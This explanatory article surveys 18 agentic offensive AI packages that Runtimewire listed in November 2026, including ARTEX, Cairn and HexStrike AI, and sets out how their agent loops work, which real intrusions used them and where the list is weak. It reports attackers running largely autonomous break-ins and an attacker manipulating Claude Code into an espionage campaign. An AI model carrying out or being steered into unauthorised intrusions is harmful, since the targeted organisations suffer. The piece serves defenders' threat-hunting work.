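# Runtimewire's November 2026 list of 18 offensive AI packages

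## The list and the warnings that led to it

On 9 November 2026 (UTC) the online publication Runtimewire ran an article by Ryan Merket that named 18 software packages and urged network defenders to watch for them. The packages use AI agents to find and exploit security flaws. In the ten days before the article, Google and Microsoft had both warned that intruders were using one of these packages, ARTEX, against real organisations.

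The 18 are ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrike, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, PentestGPT, PentestAgent, AutoPentester, VulnBot, RedAmon, MAPTA, Strix, Shannon, BugTraceAI, Nebula, hackingBuddyGPT, HexStrike AI and CAI.

### Terms

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The owner usually sets limits on what the testers may touch. Without permission, the same acts are an intrusion, so software that is good for one tends to be good for the other. For example, the pseudonymous developer Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope. Criminals and other intruders were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

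In this field, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. A chatbot that answers a question about a security flaw is not an agent, because a person still has to act on the answer.

An agentic offensive framework is software that runs one or more AI agents to carry out several steps of an intrusion or a penetration test. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the term official standing in an alert three weeks after the list. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) defines them as frameworks, driven by large language models, that "use super intelligence (SI) agents to automate stages of offensive cyber activities". CISA and the FBI use "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", and the FBI applies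 it to agents that run on ordinary commercial models such as Claude and GPT.

These tools still had no standard name in late 2026. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat research arm, wrote of "AI-enabled penetration testing frameworks" in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). The FBI preferred "autonomous penetration testing framework", and Google used both "offensive" and "pentesting" for the same group of tools. Some of these labels describe the maker's intent, and others describe what an intruder does. Two warnings that use different labels may well describe the same software.

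The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that AI models use to call outside tools. Once a programmer has wrapped a tool in MCP, any AI program that supports the standard can use it. Cisco Talos reported that HexStrike AI connects through MCP to general-purpose coding assistants, including Claude Code. ARTEX also accepts additional tools through MCP, which Talos said was why its analysts kept finding ARTEX on servers alongside other attack software. The person running a package may have added many tools to it, so its name doesn't reliably indicate what a particular copy can do.

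Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub, the site where many programmers share their code, on 8 October 2026, after reports of abuse. The FBI found that the software kept spreading through forks (independent copies that others can change and republish), localised versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. By the time Merket wrote, the original had been taken down and "ARTEX" referred to a small group of related programs.

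An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can close a customer's account when it notices misuse, but it can't cut off access to a copy that somebody has already downloaded. This matters for the packages because a framework is often separate from the model that drives it. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among those ARTEX can use, along with DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

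### From prompts to agents

The Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, reports regularly on how attackers misuse AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, described a shift from early AI-assisted operations to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google, 2026), published on 8 September and subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", covered misuse of Google's own Gemini as well as other companies' tools. CyberInsider reported that Google drew on investigations by its incident-response business Mandiant, its tracking of known groups, and activity detected by the defences on its own platforms. This evidence is closer to the events than most writing on the subject, though outsiders cannot inspect the underlying cases.

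In the case that got most of the attention, an intruder with a financial motive broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and used it as a base for stealing credentials from others. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the intruder used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run the whole campaign in less than six hours, and compromised thousands of credentials. The agents managed the scanning for weak points and dealt with errors without a person stepping in.

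ITPro's account mentions no ready-made package. The intruder seems to have built a framework from a general-purpose chatbot and some prepared text files. This is the best-known example of the trend that led to the list, but a defender could not have used the list to detect it, because there was no product name to match.

ITPro took its headline from John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google group, who said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". His statement is an assumption, and it covers any use of AI, including help with writing an email. Google was more reserved about agents. When its staff looked back on the September report a few weeks later, they wrote that "forward leaning adversaries" had been "beginning to transition" from basic prompting to agentic work. SecurityBrief Asia gave a similar summary, saying that advanced attackers were starting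 to use agents and that some were testing frameworks with several agents at once. Someone who read only the headline could easily think that autonomous attacks were already the norm in September.

The report also described a China-linked group, which Google calls UNC6508, hosting a local AI model on hijacked cloud machines during a campaign against US medical facilities. The model was presumably open-weight. Again, the report did not name a package.

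On 30 October, three weeks after Autumn-27 had withdrawn the original ARTEX, the Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026). The eight-author paper offers guidance on how to repair and protect systems in the face of "machine-speed intrusions", and opens by linking that guidance to the September report. Earlier warnings had described a general change in attackers' habits, but *ARTEX and Friends* named a particular product, which anyone could have downloaded over the summer.

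Microsoft followed within a week. On 5 November, its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that intruders had used ARTEX to look for application credentials that developers had left exposed on GitHub, and that agents had then acted inside the organisations those credentials gave access to. The next day, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that a group labelled Storm-3358 had begun using the framework against financial firms in October. Jones's *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (2026), published in the trade press on the same day as Merket's article, presented the campaign against banks as the latest in a series of attacks with "Artex and other pen-testing tools".

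The same name appeared repeatedly in headlines about these warnings, followed only by "friends" or "other tools," which left network defenders wondering what the other tools were. ShanHolo, a user of the social network X, posted the names of further frameworks, and Merket based the article on that post.

### The article as a source

Merket openly gives the X post as the article's primary source. The Google and Microsoft warnings rest on intrusions that those companies investigated or detected, while the post rests on its writer's knowledge of available software. That knowledge may be excellent, but a security specialist who follows GitHub could compile such a list without ever having seen an attack. Runtimewire's article therefore combines a few packages that investigators had found in intruders' hands with a larger number that ShanHolo or Merket considered similar.

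Runtimewire's article names 18 packages, but its web address still contains the number 17. Runtimewire updated the article an hour after publishing it, and most likely someone added a name after the address was set. News sites often do this and it hardly discredits the list, but it suggests that the total was still changing that day, so "18" is best read as the length of one version of the list.

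A more serious problem is that the page appears to contradict itself about CyberStrike. In the text, Merket groups CyberStrike with the packages that had already appeared in incident reporting. In the page's description, the short summary that search engines and social networks show, Runtimewire says that Google's report did not name CyberStrike. Both statements could be true if another investigator had found CyberStrike in an intrusion. The description and the text may also come from different drafts, or somebody may have confused CyberStrike with CyberStrikeAI, a separate entry on the list.

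Later evidence slightly favours a mix-up of names but does not settle the matter. At the end of November, CISA gave examples of frameworks it had seen intruders use, naming ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and "Cyber Strike AI". The last name matches CyberStrikeAI apart from the spacing. Plain CyberStrike is absent, but this proves little because CISA introduced the five names with "such as". *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, an undated analysis by the security company Resecurity, includes CyberStrike among tools that lower the barriers to finding and exploiting flaws, but a listing in a survey of tools does not show that CyberStrike was used in an incident. Merket's article alone is not enough to count CyberStrike as a package with documented misuse, which requires a named security firm or public agency to have reported its use in an unauthorised intrusion.

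Resecurity's analysis also helps check how complete the list is. It names seven tools: T3MP3ST, Strix, CyberStrike, XBOW, PentAGI, PentestGPT and Nebula. All but T3MP3ST and XBOW are on Merket's list. A more significant omission is Hephaestus, a framework that Cisco Talos described four days after Merket's article as a case of a fully automated attack, from the first look at a target onwards. Actual use by intruders matters most to a defender, and by that standard Hephaestus has a stronger claim to a place than most of the tools Merket included. Such gaps are unsurprising in a list that started from one person's post, and Merket may not have known of Hephaestus. But they mean that the 18 packages are not a complete count and can't be used to work out what share of such tools intruders have adopted.

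Merket's stated aim was to give defenders a concrete inventory to hunt against. In security work, "hunting" means searching one's own networks and records for signs of an intruder before any alarm has gone off. A program's name is more useful for this than a general warning about AI-driven attacks, because defenders can obtain a copy of the program and see what traces it leaves. An inventory can serve that purpose even if it is incomplete and one or two entries are miscategorized.

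The names alone may not be enough to show that offensive AI tools are now numerous, powerful and in many hands, though a list of 18 packages gives that impression. Software only has to exist and be noticed to get onto a list like this one. An experimental program that a handful of researchers have ever run gets the same single line as ARTEX, which intruders had used against banks. Readers would have to check the code, the published tests and the incident reports to learn whether a given package works, who can get it and whether anyone has used it to break into anything.

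## What makes a hacking tool "agentic"

The word "agentic" is most useful for tools like the newer packages, in which a language model picks the next step after receiving the result of the last one. CISA instead defines agentic offensive frameworks by the stages of an attack that they automate. The FBI's notice on ARTEX took a similar approach. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarised it as describing an "agentic platform" that automates several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance (the first look at a target) to the removal of stolen data. But programmers could automate several stages long before language models. A script written twenty years ago could scan a network, try one known attack on every machine that seemed vulnerable to it, and copy files from wherever the attack worked. Nobody would call that script an agent, because the programmer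 had fixed every step in advance.

### The parts of the loop

An agentic package needs a language model, a loop that keeps calling the model, a set of security tools, a record of findings and a rule for when to stop. Justin Elze described the cycle in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, which the security firm TrustedSec published ten days after the list. The model only produces text, so if it proposes looking at a web page, the framework has to fetch the page and pass the contents back. Penetration testers already used most of the tools, and Elze noted that very little of the network behaviour is new.

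The framework keeps this record outside the model because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. In a job that lasts many hours, early results would otherwise no longer fit, and agents also have trouble keeping to a coherent plan over a long task. The framework supplies the recorded findings again with each request for a decision. The record also lets agents working on the same target use each other's findings.

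A scanner stops when it reaches the end of its list of checks, but a model can nearly always propose something else to try, so it is harder to determine when an agentic tool should stop. According to Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Cairn continues until the model decides that the goal is met, the options run out or the operator stops it. The article covers *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Single operations in that campaign lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Cairn's rule is weak because the model can be wrong about whether it has met the goal.

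A run can have all five parts in place and still achieve nothing, because someone also has to give the software access to something. In Elze's division of labour, the model supplies reasoning and proposed actions; the framework supplies tools, execution, stored state and permissions; and the deployment, the particular copy somebody has set up, supplies the actual access. A copy that starts with a working staff password has much more access than one that starts with only a web address. Changing the model matters too. The attackers in the Cairn campaign appear to have compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, switching to "Pro" for targets where "Flash" had failed.

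### ARTEX and Cairn

ARTEX divides the work among agents with different jobs. According to Cisco Talos, the operator gives it a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools. The framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph, which is a set of points with links between them. An asset might be a machine or an account, and a finding might be a weakness in one of them. If a worker discovered that one machine trusts another, the agent working on the second machine could then see that link in the graph.

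PentAGI has a similar hierarchy. According to OODA Loop's *PentAGI*, an orchestrator agent receives the goal and coordinates three specialists, including a researcher, and the system divides the work into flows, tasks, subtasks and actions.

In contrast, oritera's *Cairn* treats a penetration test as a search problem with a known starting point, a defined goal and an unknown path between them. Its developers say that the software "defines no roles, no workflows", and it has no planner to divide up the objective at the start. In each turn, the model reviews the facts it has confirmed so far and chooses one next action. Cairn runs the action and adds the result to the facts the model reviews in the next turn.

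Cairn's workers can still follow different ideas at the same time, and each adds what it learns to the same body of facts. DEV.co's *Cairn* describes this as a "blackboard architecture", an old AI term for a design in which several programs read from and write to one common store. Cairn differs from ARTEX mainly in where the plan comes from. ARTEX has an agent that makes the plan, whereas any plan in Cairn emerges from a series of single choices.

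A planner has to divide up the objective before anyone knows much about the target, so some of its tasks may rest on bad guesses. Cairn commits to less at the outset, but it relies heavily on its facts being true. If the model misreads a reply and the framework logs the mistake, every later choice will start from it. Any shared record can have this problem, including ARTEX's graph.

### A worked example

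Suppose a college builds a small practice network for its security students, with a public website, a print server and an archive. The objective is to read a text file that the instructors have put in the archive. They allow the agent to touch all three machines.

The agent starts with only the network's address and the goal. It first checks which machines respond to outside connections. The website and the print server respond, but the archive does not. The model still proposes contacting the archive directly because the file is there. The attempt fails, and the framework records that the archive refuses outside connections.

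After this failure, trying the archive again from outside looks like a waste of time, and a machine that can already reach it looks much more promising than before. The model chooses to read the website's public pages. One includes a note to staff that the print server collects documents from the archive every night. The agent signs in to the print server with a guest account the instructors created for the exercise. The text file is in last night's batch, so the agent reads it there and stops, having met the objective without getting into the archive.

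In ARTEX, the planner might have begun with one task for each machine. The worker assigned to the archive would have made no progress, and the note about nightly collection would have reached the other workers through the graph. In Cairn, each step would have been one turn of the loop, though the route could well be the same.

The run could also have gone badly. After the refusal, a model might have contacted the archive fifty more times with slight variations. Elze says of the frameworks generally that repeated testing improves an investigation when the model uses the responses to refine or reject a hypothesis, rather than repeating a mistaken assumption. The agent might also have found an old file with the right name and reported success.

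A real intrusion in November went somewhat like the example. Amazon investigated attacks on universities in which Cairn directed the agents. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that the agents failed to break in for a day, then exploited a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet) in an AI application for medical imaging. Paganini (2026), in *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation*, adds that the agents found the flaw themselves and gained root access (full control of the machine) without human guidance. A program limited to a fixed list of known flaws could not have done this.

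### Scanners and advisers

An ordinary vulnerability scanner runs a test for each known flaw on its list, compares the replies with its rules and prints the matches. On the college's network it would report two reachable machines, perhaps with a warning about some outdated software, and then stop. It would not connect a sentence on a staff page with the contents of a print queue unless a programmer had written a rule for that. A person has to read the report and decide what to follow up, and many leads are not pursued.

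Elze says the useful change comes after this initial output. An agent might investigate an odd reply, write a small script to test an idea, or check whether a password it has found still works and what it opens. He therefore thinks that calling the new frameworks scanners undersells them, though he also says they can use a great deal of computing power on a false alarm. Scanners remain useful to intruders. Storm-3358, the group Microsoft linked to attacks on financial firms, used ARTEX alongside conventional automated tools.

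The first version of PentestGPT, from 2023, was closer to an agent but still depended on a person at every step. The model kept an outline of the test, suggested what to try next and explained how to do it. The tester carried out the suggestion by hand and pasted the output back into the program, and the model updated its outline and made another suggestion. Unlike a scanner, the model chose steps based on earlier results, but it couldn't carry them out itself. The tester could ignore a foolish or dangerous suggestion, and the test couldn't continue without the tester.

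An adviser of this kind is not an agent in the sense used here, but it can become one with little more than software that carries out its suggestions and returns the results. The person's role can also vary within a single product, since many coding assistants can either ask the user to approve each command or run commands without asking. With approval on, the user still checks every action, at least until approving becomes a habit. Autonomy therefore depends partly on settings, and readers may not be able to tell from a product's description which settings its users have chosen.

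### How much the operator still does

Evidence of what operators type is rare because it is normally stored on their own machines. The security company Check Point obtained some after finding ten misconfigured ARTEX servers that exposed their entire databases. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers could set an initial objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

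Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, describes a campaign against cryptocurrency targets in which the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. The campaign had 292 objectives, which led to 230 findings and 400,791 agent messages, or almost 1,400 messages per objective. In other cases, the operators mostly checked on progress or asked whether the agents had broken into a target, and occasionally changed the priorities.

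The same campaign earned the attacker nothing, which suggests that full autonomy doesn't guarantee good results. The agents found serious vulnerabilities, but they sometimes took a successful reply from a web service as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. Such a reply may mean only that the service processed the request. Letting a model judge its own success allows this kind of error, which an operator who checked in more often might have noticed.

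Ten servers is a small sample, and all of their owners had failed to secure them. Owners who are careless about security may also supervise their agents less than other attackers do. It is unclear whether a person wrote all 292 objectives or whether ARTEX's planner derived some of them from broader goals. If a person wrote them, the phrase "no further prompts" leaves out a fair amount of human work at the start.

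Human work can also be hidden in the set-up. In the Cairn campaign, the attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. But one task, against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, came preloaded with the addresses of the company's remote-access gateways, along with group names and shared passwords. Somebody had gathered these beforehand, though the agents may have worked alone after that.

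SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that, as of September, Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported a narrower caveat, that Google had not seen pipelines that discovered and exploited zero-days from end to end. The narrower version is probably closer to what Google meant, since the same report described a credential theft campaign that ran largely without its operator. The universities case has since made even that version out of date on finding and exploiting the flaw, though a person presumably still chose Cairn, the model and the targets.

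The packages leave different amounts of work to the operator. Early PentestGPT left every action to a person. ARTEX and Cairn need a person mainly at the start, to choose a target and a goal, and then run for hours or days. Neither design prevents an operator from stepping in.

### Is HexStrike AI an agent?

HexStrike AI is hard to classify because it doesn't include a model or a client to run one. It is a server that offers security tools over MCP, and a separate AI program, such as Claude Code or the code editor VS Code, connects to it and requests them. Press Portal's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) puts the number of tools at more than 150.

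The same article confusingly calls the tools "agents". A program that scans a machine when instructed to is a tool, whether the instruction comes from a person or another program. If such programs counted as agents, a traditional penetration tester with 150 of them on a laptop would have 150 agents. The article also describes a layer that translates a vague request into a sequence of precise technical steps, so HexStrike AI does somewhat more than a plain collection of tools would. It still needs a request to translate, and the connected AI program has to interpret the results and decide what to request next.

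HexStrike AI counts as an agentic offensive framework because an agent can use it to carry out several steps of an attack, so it was reasonable for CISA to include it among its examples. It is not an agent on its own, because it needs a connected AI program to choose each step. How autonomous a HexStrike AI operation is depends largely on that program and on whether it asks its user before acting.

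### Does an attacker need a package at all?

If a general AI program can supply everything that HexStrike AI lacks, it may also work without HexStrike AI. A good test case is the six-hour credential theft campaign that Google described in September, which the attacker ran with a coding chatbot and some written instructions.

The attack had all the working parts of the loop. A coding chatbot of this sort already has a model and can run programs and read the errors that come back. The attacker's playbooks explained how to scan for weaknesses and collect credentials, and the agents also switched between internet addresses on their own. Working from inside a victim's cloud account helped the attacker too, because the traffic came from that organisation's legitimate addresses. Google considered the case important because of its speed and independence, since the techniques were not new.

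Google also found a separate home-made system, called Recon, on an exposed server. CyberInsider reports that it had instruction files, a knowledge file and a memory folder, which look like a simple version of the record that ARTEX keeps in a graph. Recon later appeared as a dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

In November 2025, eight months before ARTEX came out, the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes an attacker who manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, into carrying out work from reconnaissance to the removal of data, largely autonomously. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

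A dedicated package is therefore a convenience that saves the attacker from writing playbooks, connecting tools and working out how several agents should share their findings. This may matter a great deal to someone who couldn't do these things alone. Google's September report describes a China-linked espionage group that used Gemini to try to design its own penetration testing framework but never succeeded. The group may have failed because building one is difficult, or because Google disabled the assets tied to the effort before the group could finish.

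Cairn is also hard to separate from a general agent. Its developers present it as a problem-solving engine that could also be used for mathematical proof, and DEV.co lists Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, among the systems that can serve as its workers. Someone who runs Cairn with Codex is using a general coding agent, while Cairn provides the shared record and a way to coordinate several workers.

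## How the eighteen packages differ

Universities, companies and individual developers built the 18 packages for different jobs. About two-thirds are full agent systems, in which one or more agents choose and carry out the steps of a test. HexStrike AI is a tool server. Shannon is a source-code tester that reads an application's code before attacking a running copy. hackingBuddyGPT is a research harness for running the same experiment with different models. Nebula and the early PentestGPT are assistants that advise a person.

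A question mark in the table means no reliable evidence settles the point. For the university packages, "first release" is usually the paper's date, and the code may have come out at another time.

| Package | Maker | Origin | First release | Type | Main targets | Licence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | "Autumn-27" | Individual | July 2026 | Full agent system | Networks, websites | AGPL-3.0 | Original withdrawn; copies circulate |
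| Cairn | "oritera" | Individual or group (?) | ? | Full agent system | Networks, applications | ? | In use |
| CyberStrike | CyberStrike team | Small team (?) | By July 2026 | Full agent system | Web, mobile, cloud, internal networks | AGPL-3.0 | Available in mid-2026; since then ? |
| PentAGI | VXControl | Small team (?) | 2025 | Full agent system | Networks, websites | Open source; terms ? | In use |
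| CyberStrikeAI | Independent developer, then ThreatBook | Individual, then company | By January 2026 | Full agent system | Networks, websites | Apache-2.0 | Discontinued; forks remain |
| PentestGPT | Deng and colleagues | University | 2023 | Assistant; later also an agent | Websites, practice machines | MIT | Available; upkeep ? |
| PentestAgent | Shen and colleagues, or another project | University (?) | Paper, November 2024 | Full agent system | Networks, applications | ? | ? |
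| AutoPentester | Ginige and colleagues | University | Paper, October 2025 | Full agent system | Networked machines | ? | ? |
| VulnBot | Kong and colleagues | Research institute | Paper, January 2025 | Full agent system | Networked machines | ? | ? |
| RedAmon | Independent developer | Individual | ? | Full agent system | Networks, websites | ? | ? |
| MAPTA | David and Gervais | University | Paper, August 2025 | Full agent system | Websites | ? | ? |
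| Strix | Strix | Company | 2025 | Full agent system | Websites, application code | Apache-2.0 | Active |
| Shannon | Keygraph | Company | 2025 | Source-code tester | Websites and their interfaces | AGPL-3.0 | Available, with paid editions |
| BugTraceAI | ? | Individual (?) | ? | Full agent system (?) | Websites | ? | ? |
| Nebula | Beryllium Security | Company | ? | Assistant | Whatever the user is testing | BSD-2-Clause | Available, with a paid edition |
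| hackingBuddyGPT | Happe, Cito and colleagues | University | 2023 | Research harness | Linux and Windows machines | MIT | Available in mid-2026; since then ? |
| HexStrike AI | OTT Cybersecurity | Company | By August 2025 | Tool server | Networks, websites, cloud, program files | Open source; terms ? | In use |
| CAI | Alias Robotics | Company | April 2025 | Full agent system | Networks, applications, robots | MIT and proprietary | Slowing; archived ? |

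The MIT, BSD and Apache licences let others reuse code with few conditions. AGPL-3.0 also requires anyone who runs a changed version as an online service to share the changes with its users.

### Packages from universities and research institutes

PentestGPT began at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *Top 10 AI Pentest Tools*, a list by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, describes PentestGPT's separate modules for reading results, choosing tasks and writing commands. Resecurity still classed PentestGPT as an adviser in 2026, although a December 2025 version had added an agent that carries out the steps itself.

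Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna made hackingBuddyGPT for other researchers, who can use it to build a small agent in about 50 lines of code. It focuses on privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary account on a machine to full control of it. An attacker must already have access to the machine, so the package covers less of an intrusion than most of the others.

PentestAgent, described in a 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, gives its agents a searchable store of security documents. The model can look up a known attack there, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

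VulnBot comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Kong and colleagues split the test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, with agents for each phase. A graph records which tasks must finish before others can start.

Ginige and colleagues at the University of Sydney designed AutoPentester to remove the manual work that PentestGPT left to the tester. The user gives it a machine's network address, and it runs common security tools and revises its strategy as results come in.

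MAPTA is a web testing system by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais of University College London. Its coordinator gives work to agents in isolated environments. A separate agent checks whether a suspected flaw can be exploited, to guard against false reports of success.

### Packages from companies

Strix also tests whether a flaw works before reporting it, and it can suggest a repair. Its maker sells a hosted version to developers who want to check each change to their software. *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (Schapiro, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Strix's staff pointed the agent at Baseten, an AI hosting firm they were considering, without supplying a password or source code. In about 25 minutes the agent found a working access token in a public software image from 2023. The token gave administrator rights over Baseten's main product code. This is the maker's own account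 of a success, but Schapiro says Baseten confirmed the problem as critical and replaced the token by the next afternoon.

Shannon's agents first read an application's source code, then try the most promising attacks on a running copy. Its report includes only flaws with a repeatable demonstration. SOCRadar notes that the free edition requires the source code, and that Keygraph sells testing from the outside in its paid editions. The free edition is therefore a poor fit for an intruder who can see only a company's website, unless the site runs open-source software or its code has leaked.

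CAI is both a finished security agent and a kit for building others. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2026) present it in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, along with what they call the first classification of autonomy levels in cybersecurity, and predict that most cybersecurity actions will be autonomous by 2028. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that specialises in robot security, but two are at Austrian universities, so CAI would fit almost as well among the academic packages. Alias Robotics also rents out its own security models for use with CAI.

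Nebula puts a language model into the tester's terminal, where it can explain a tool's output, write a script or keep notes. Beryllium Security reserves the autonomous mode for its commercial edition, Nebula Pro, so the free edition is hard to call an agentic offensive framework, though Resecurity points out that a user can still automate commands through it.

HexStrike AI, which SOCRadar credits to OTT Cybersecurity, is a tool server with an unusually wide range. It includes tools for taking apart program files and solving puzzles from hacking competitions. NyxStrike, formerly the community edition of HexStrike, offers more than 185 tools.

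### Packages from individuals and small teams

ARTEX stands out more for its record of misuse than for its planner and workers, which several other packages also have. Its web dashboard shows tasks, traffic and findings. An operator can give ARTEX test accounts as well as a goal.

Cairn, a general problem-solver with no planner, is more unusual in design.

CyberStrike advertises more than 7,300 skills (written procedures that an agent can follow), the most of any package in Resecurity's survey. About 3,500 of them seem to correspond to entries in two public catalogues, one of attack tests and the other of recommended security settings. CyberStrike is more distinctive for its team's own open-weight model, CyberStrike-OffSec-35B, released in mid-2026. The model's smallest version can run on a good consumer graphics card.

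CyberStrikeAI combines administrative controls with functions for controlling machines after a break-in. According to SOCRadar, managers could require approval for actions, restrict each user's role and keep audit logs, and the software blocked government domains by default. It also had a module for sending encrypted instructions to compromised machines. A legitimate tester may need such a module to imitate a determined attacker, but it also makes the package more useful to real attackers.

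PentAGI runs its tools inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the operator's machine, and keeps a long-term memory of strategies that have worked. The container protects the machine from the tools but doesn't protect the target. Resecurity says the operator is entirely responsible for safety.

RedAmon stores the information it gathers about a target in a graph database. In the versions its developer first described, its agent used that database to choose an attack. BugTraceAI focuses on websites. There is little independent writing about either package, and SOCRadar's list includes neither.

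### Confusing names

CyberStrike and CyberStrikeAI are separate projects with different makers, code and licences. CyberStrikeAI was more popular, with about 7,400 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks) and more than 1,300 forks before its owner removed it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Resecurity counted about 1,100 stars and 184 forks for CyberStrike in mid-2026.

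CyberStrikeAI's misuse is also better documented. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which attackers broke in, used CyberStrikeAI, and ended up controlling whole networks. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) lists Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as the frameworks, besides ARTEX, that Google had noted hackers using. This is consistent with Runtimewire's summary, which says that Google did not name CyberStrike.

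Merket may still have had a reason for placing CyberStrike among the packages found in incidents. Resecurity says that CyberStrike appeared in reporting on FortiBleed, a campaign that reportedly compromised about 74,000 FortiGate firewalls, but advises caution because some of the references are in marketing material. Researchers had tied CyberStrikeAI to another campaign against FortiGate firewalls in March. Because the names are similar and both campaigns involved FortiGate firewalls, a writer could easily attach an incident to the wrong package. Of the two, only CyberStrikeAI counts as having documented misuse until an investigator confirms CyberStrike's link to FortiBleed.

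PentestAgent is harder to identify because two projects have used the name. Shen and colleagues gave it to their research system in 2024, and a separate open-source project for working testers and bug hunters, formerly called GHOSTCREW, adopted it later. Readers can't tell from the name alone which one ShanHolo and Merket meant, and studying one would teach a defender little about the other.

ARTEX's name is clear enough, but Runtimewire's article links it to a GitHub account other than that of its author, Autumn-27. The original had been offline for a month by then, so a link to it would not have worked. Cox spoke to several people who were distributing copies, and the linked account probably belongs to another such distributor, though nothing public shows who controls it.

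The difference matters to anyone examining the software, because a test of a republished version may not show what Autumn-27's original, or the copy an intruder is running, would do. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for somebody other than the user. There is no evidence that this was the copy Merket linked to.

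### Whether CAI is archived

Merket marked CAI as archived. When an owner archives a project on GitHub, it becomes read-only. Others can still copy the code, but nobody can add to it until the owner unarchives it. The label is plausible but unconfirmed.

The closest dated evidence, from about a month before the list, is beam's *Is aliasrobotics/cai still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated profile on a site that tracks AI projects. In early October it described CAI as "still maintained" but stalling. The code had last changed on 22 August, and CAI had 9,835 stars, only 38 of them gained in the previous 30 days. beam bases its verdict on signals such as these, so the profile would not reflect a decision the company had made but not yet carried out.

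Other signs suggest that development of the free edition was slowing. *cai-framework*, a page on the Python download tracker pepy.tech, dates the latest packaged version, 0.5.10, to 19 December 2025, yet Alias Robotics announced version 1.0 in March 2026. The company may have released the newer version by another route or kept it for paying customers at first. Its product page, *CAI*, promises subscribers features at least six months before they reach the open-source edition.

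Alias Robotics still uses the name CAI. Its *Scaffolds* page lists CAI beside a newer product, CSI, which can run CAI together with general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The page introduces CAI as the framework "that started it all", which may mean the company's focus has moved on.

Alias Robotics may well have archived the free code between early October and 9 November. If it did, little changed for defenders, because existing copies still work. pepy.tech counted 2,516 downloads in a recent 30-day period, including automated ones.

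### How much of the variety is real

The packages vary less than a reader might expect from a list of 18. Resecurity found that the tools it surveyed shared an architecture much like ARTEX's, which has a planner, workers and a shared record. PentAGI, VulnBot and MAPTA also follow this pattern more or less closely. CyberStrikeAI offered one single-agent mode and three multi-agent modes, so the difference between two designs could be just a setting within one package.

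The packages share many parts. PentAGI and HexStrike AI both use Nmap, which finds the services running on a network, and sqlmap, which tests websites for a common database flaw. Most of the packages can use models from several companies. If two packages run the same model and scanners, they may differ mainly in how they divide the work and what information they store. A victim would have trouble telling from the network traffic which of the two was used.

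Some of the projects are related. According to the citations in Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, CAI's lead author also co-wrote the main PentestGPT paper, and AutoPentester began as an attempt to improve on PentestGPT. CyberStrike may have started from someone else's code and kept its contributor history. Resecurity counted 460 contributors to the project but only 184 forks, which is odd because outsiders normally make a fork before they contribute.

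The packages differ substantially in a few ways. Cairn works without an overall plan, Shannon needs source code, HexStrike AI needs another program to make its decisions, and hackingBuddyGPT starts on a machine that the attacker can already use. These differences affect who would want a package and when in an attack they would use it, and are much more informative than the number of agents or skills in a product description.

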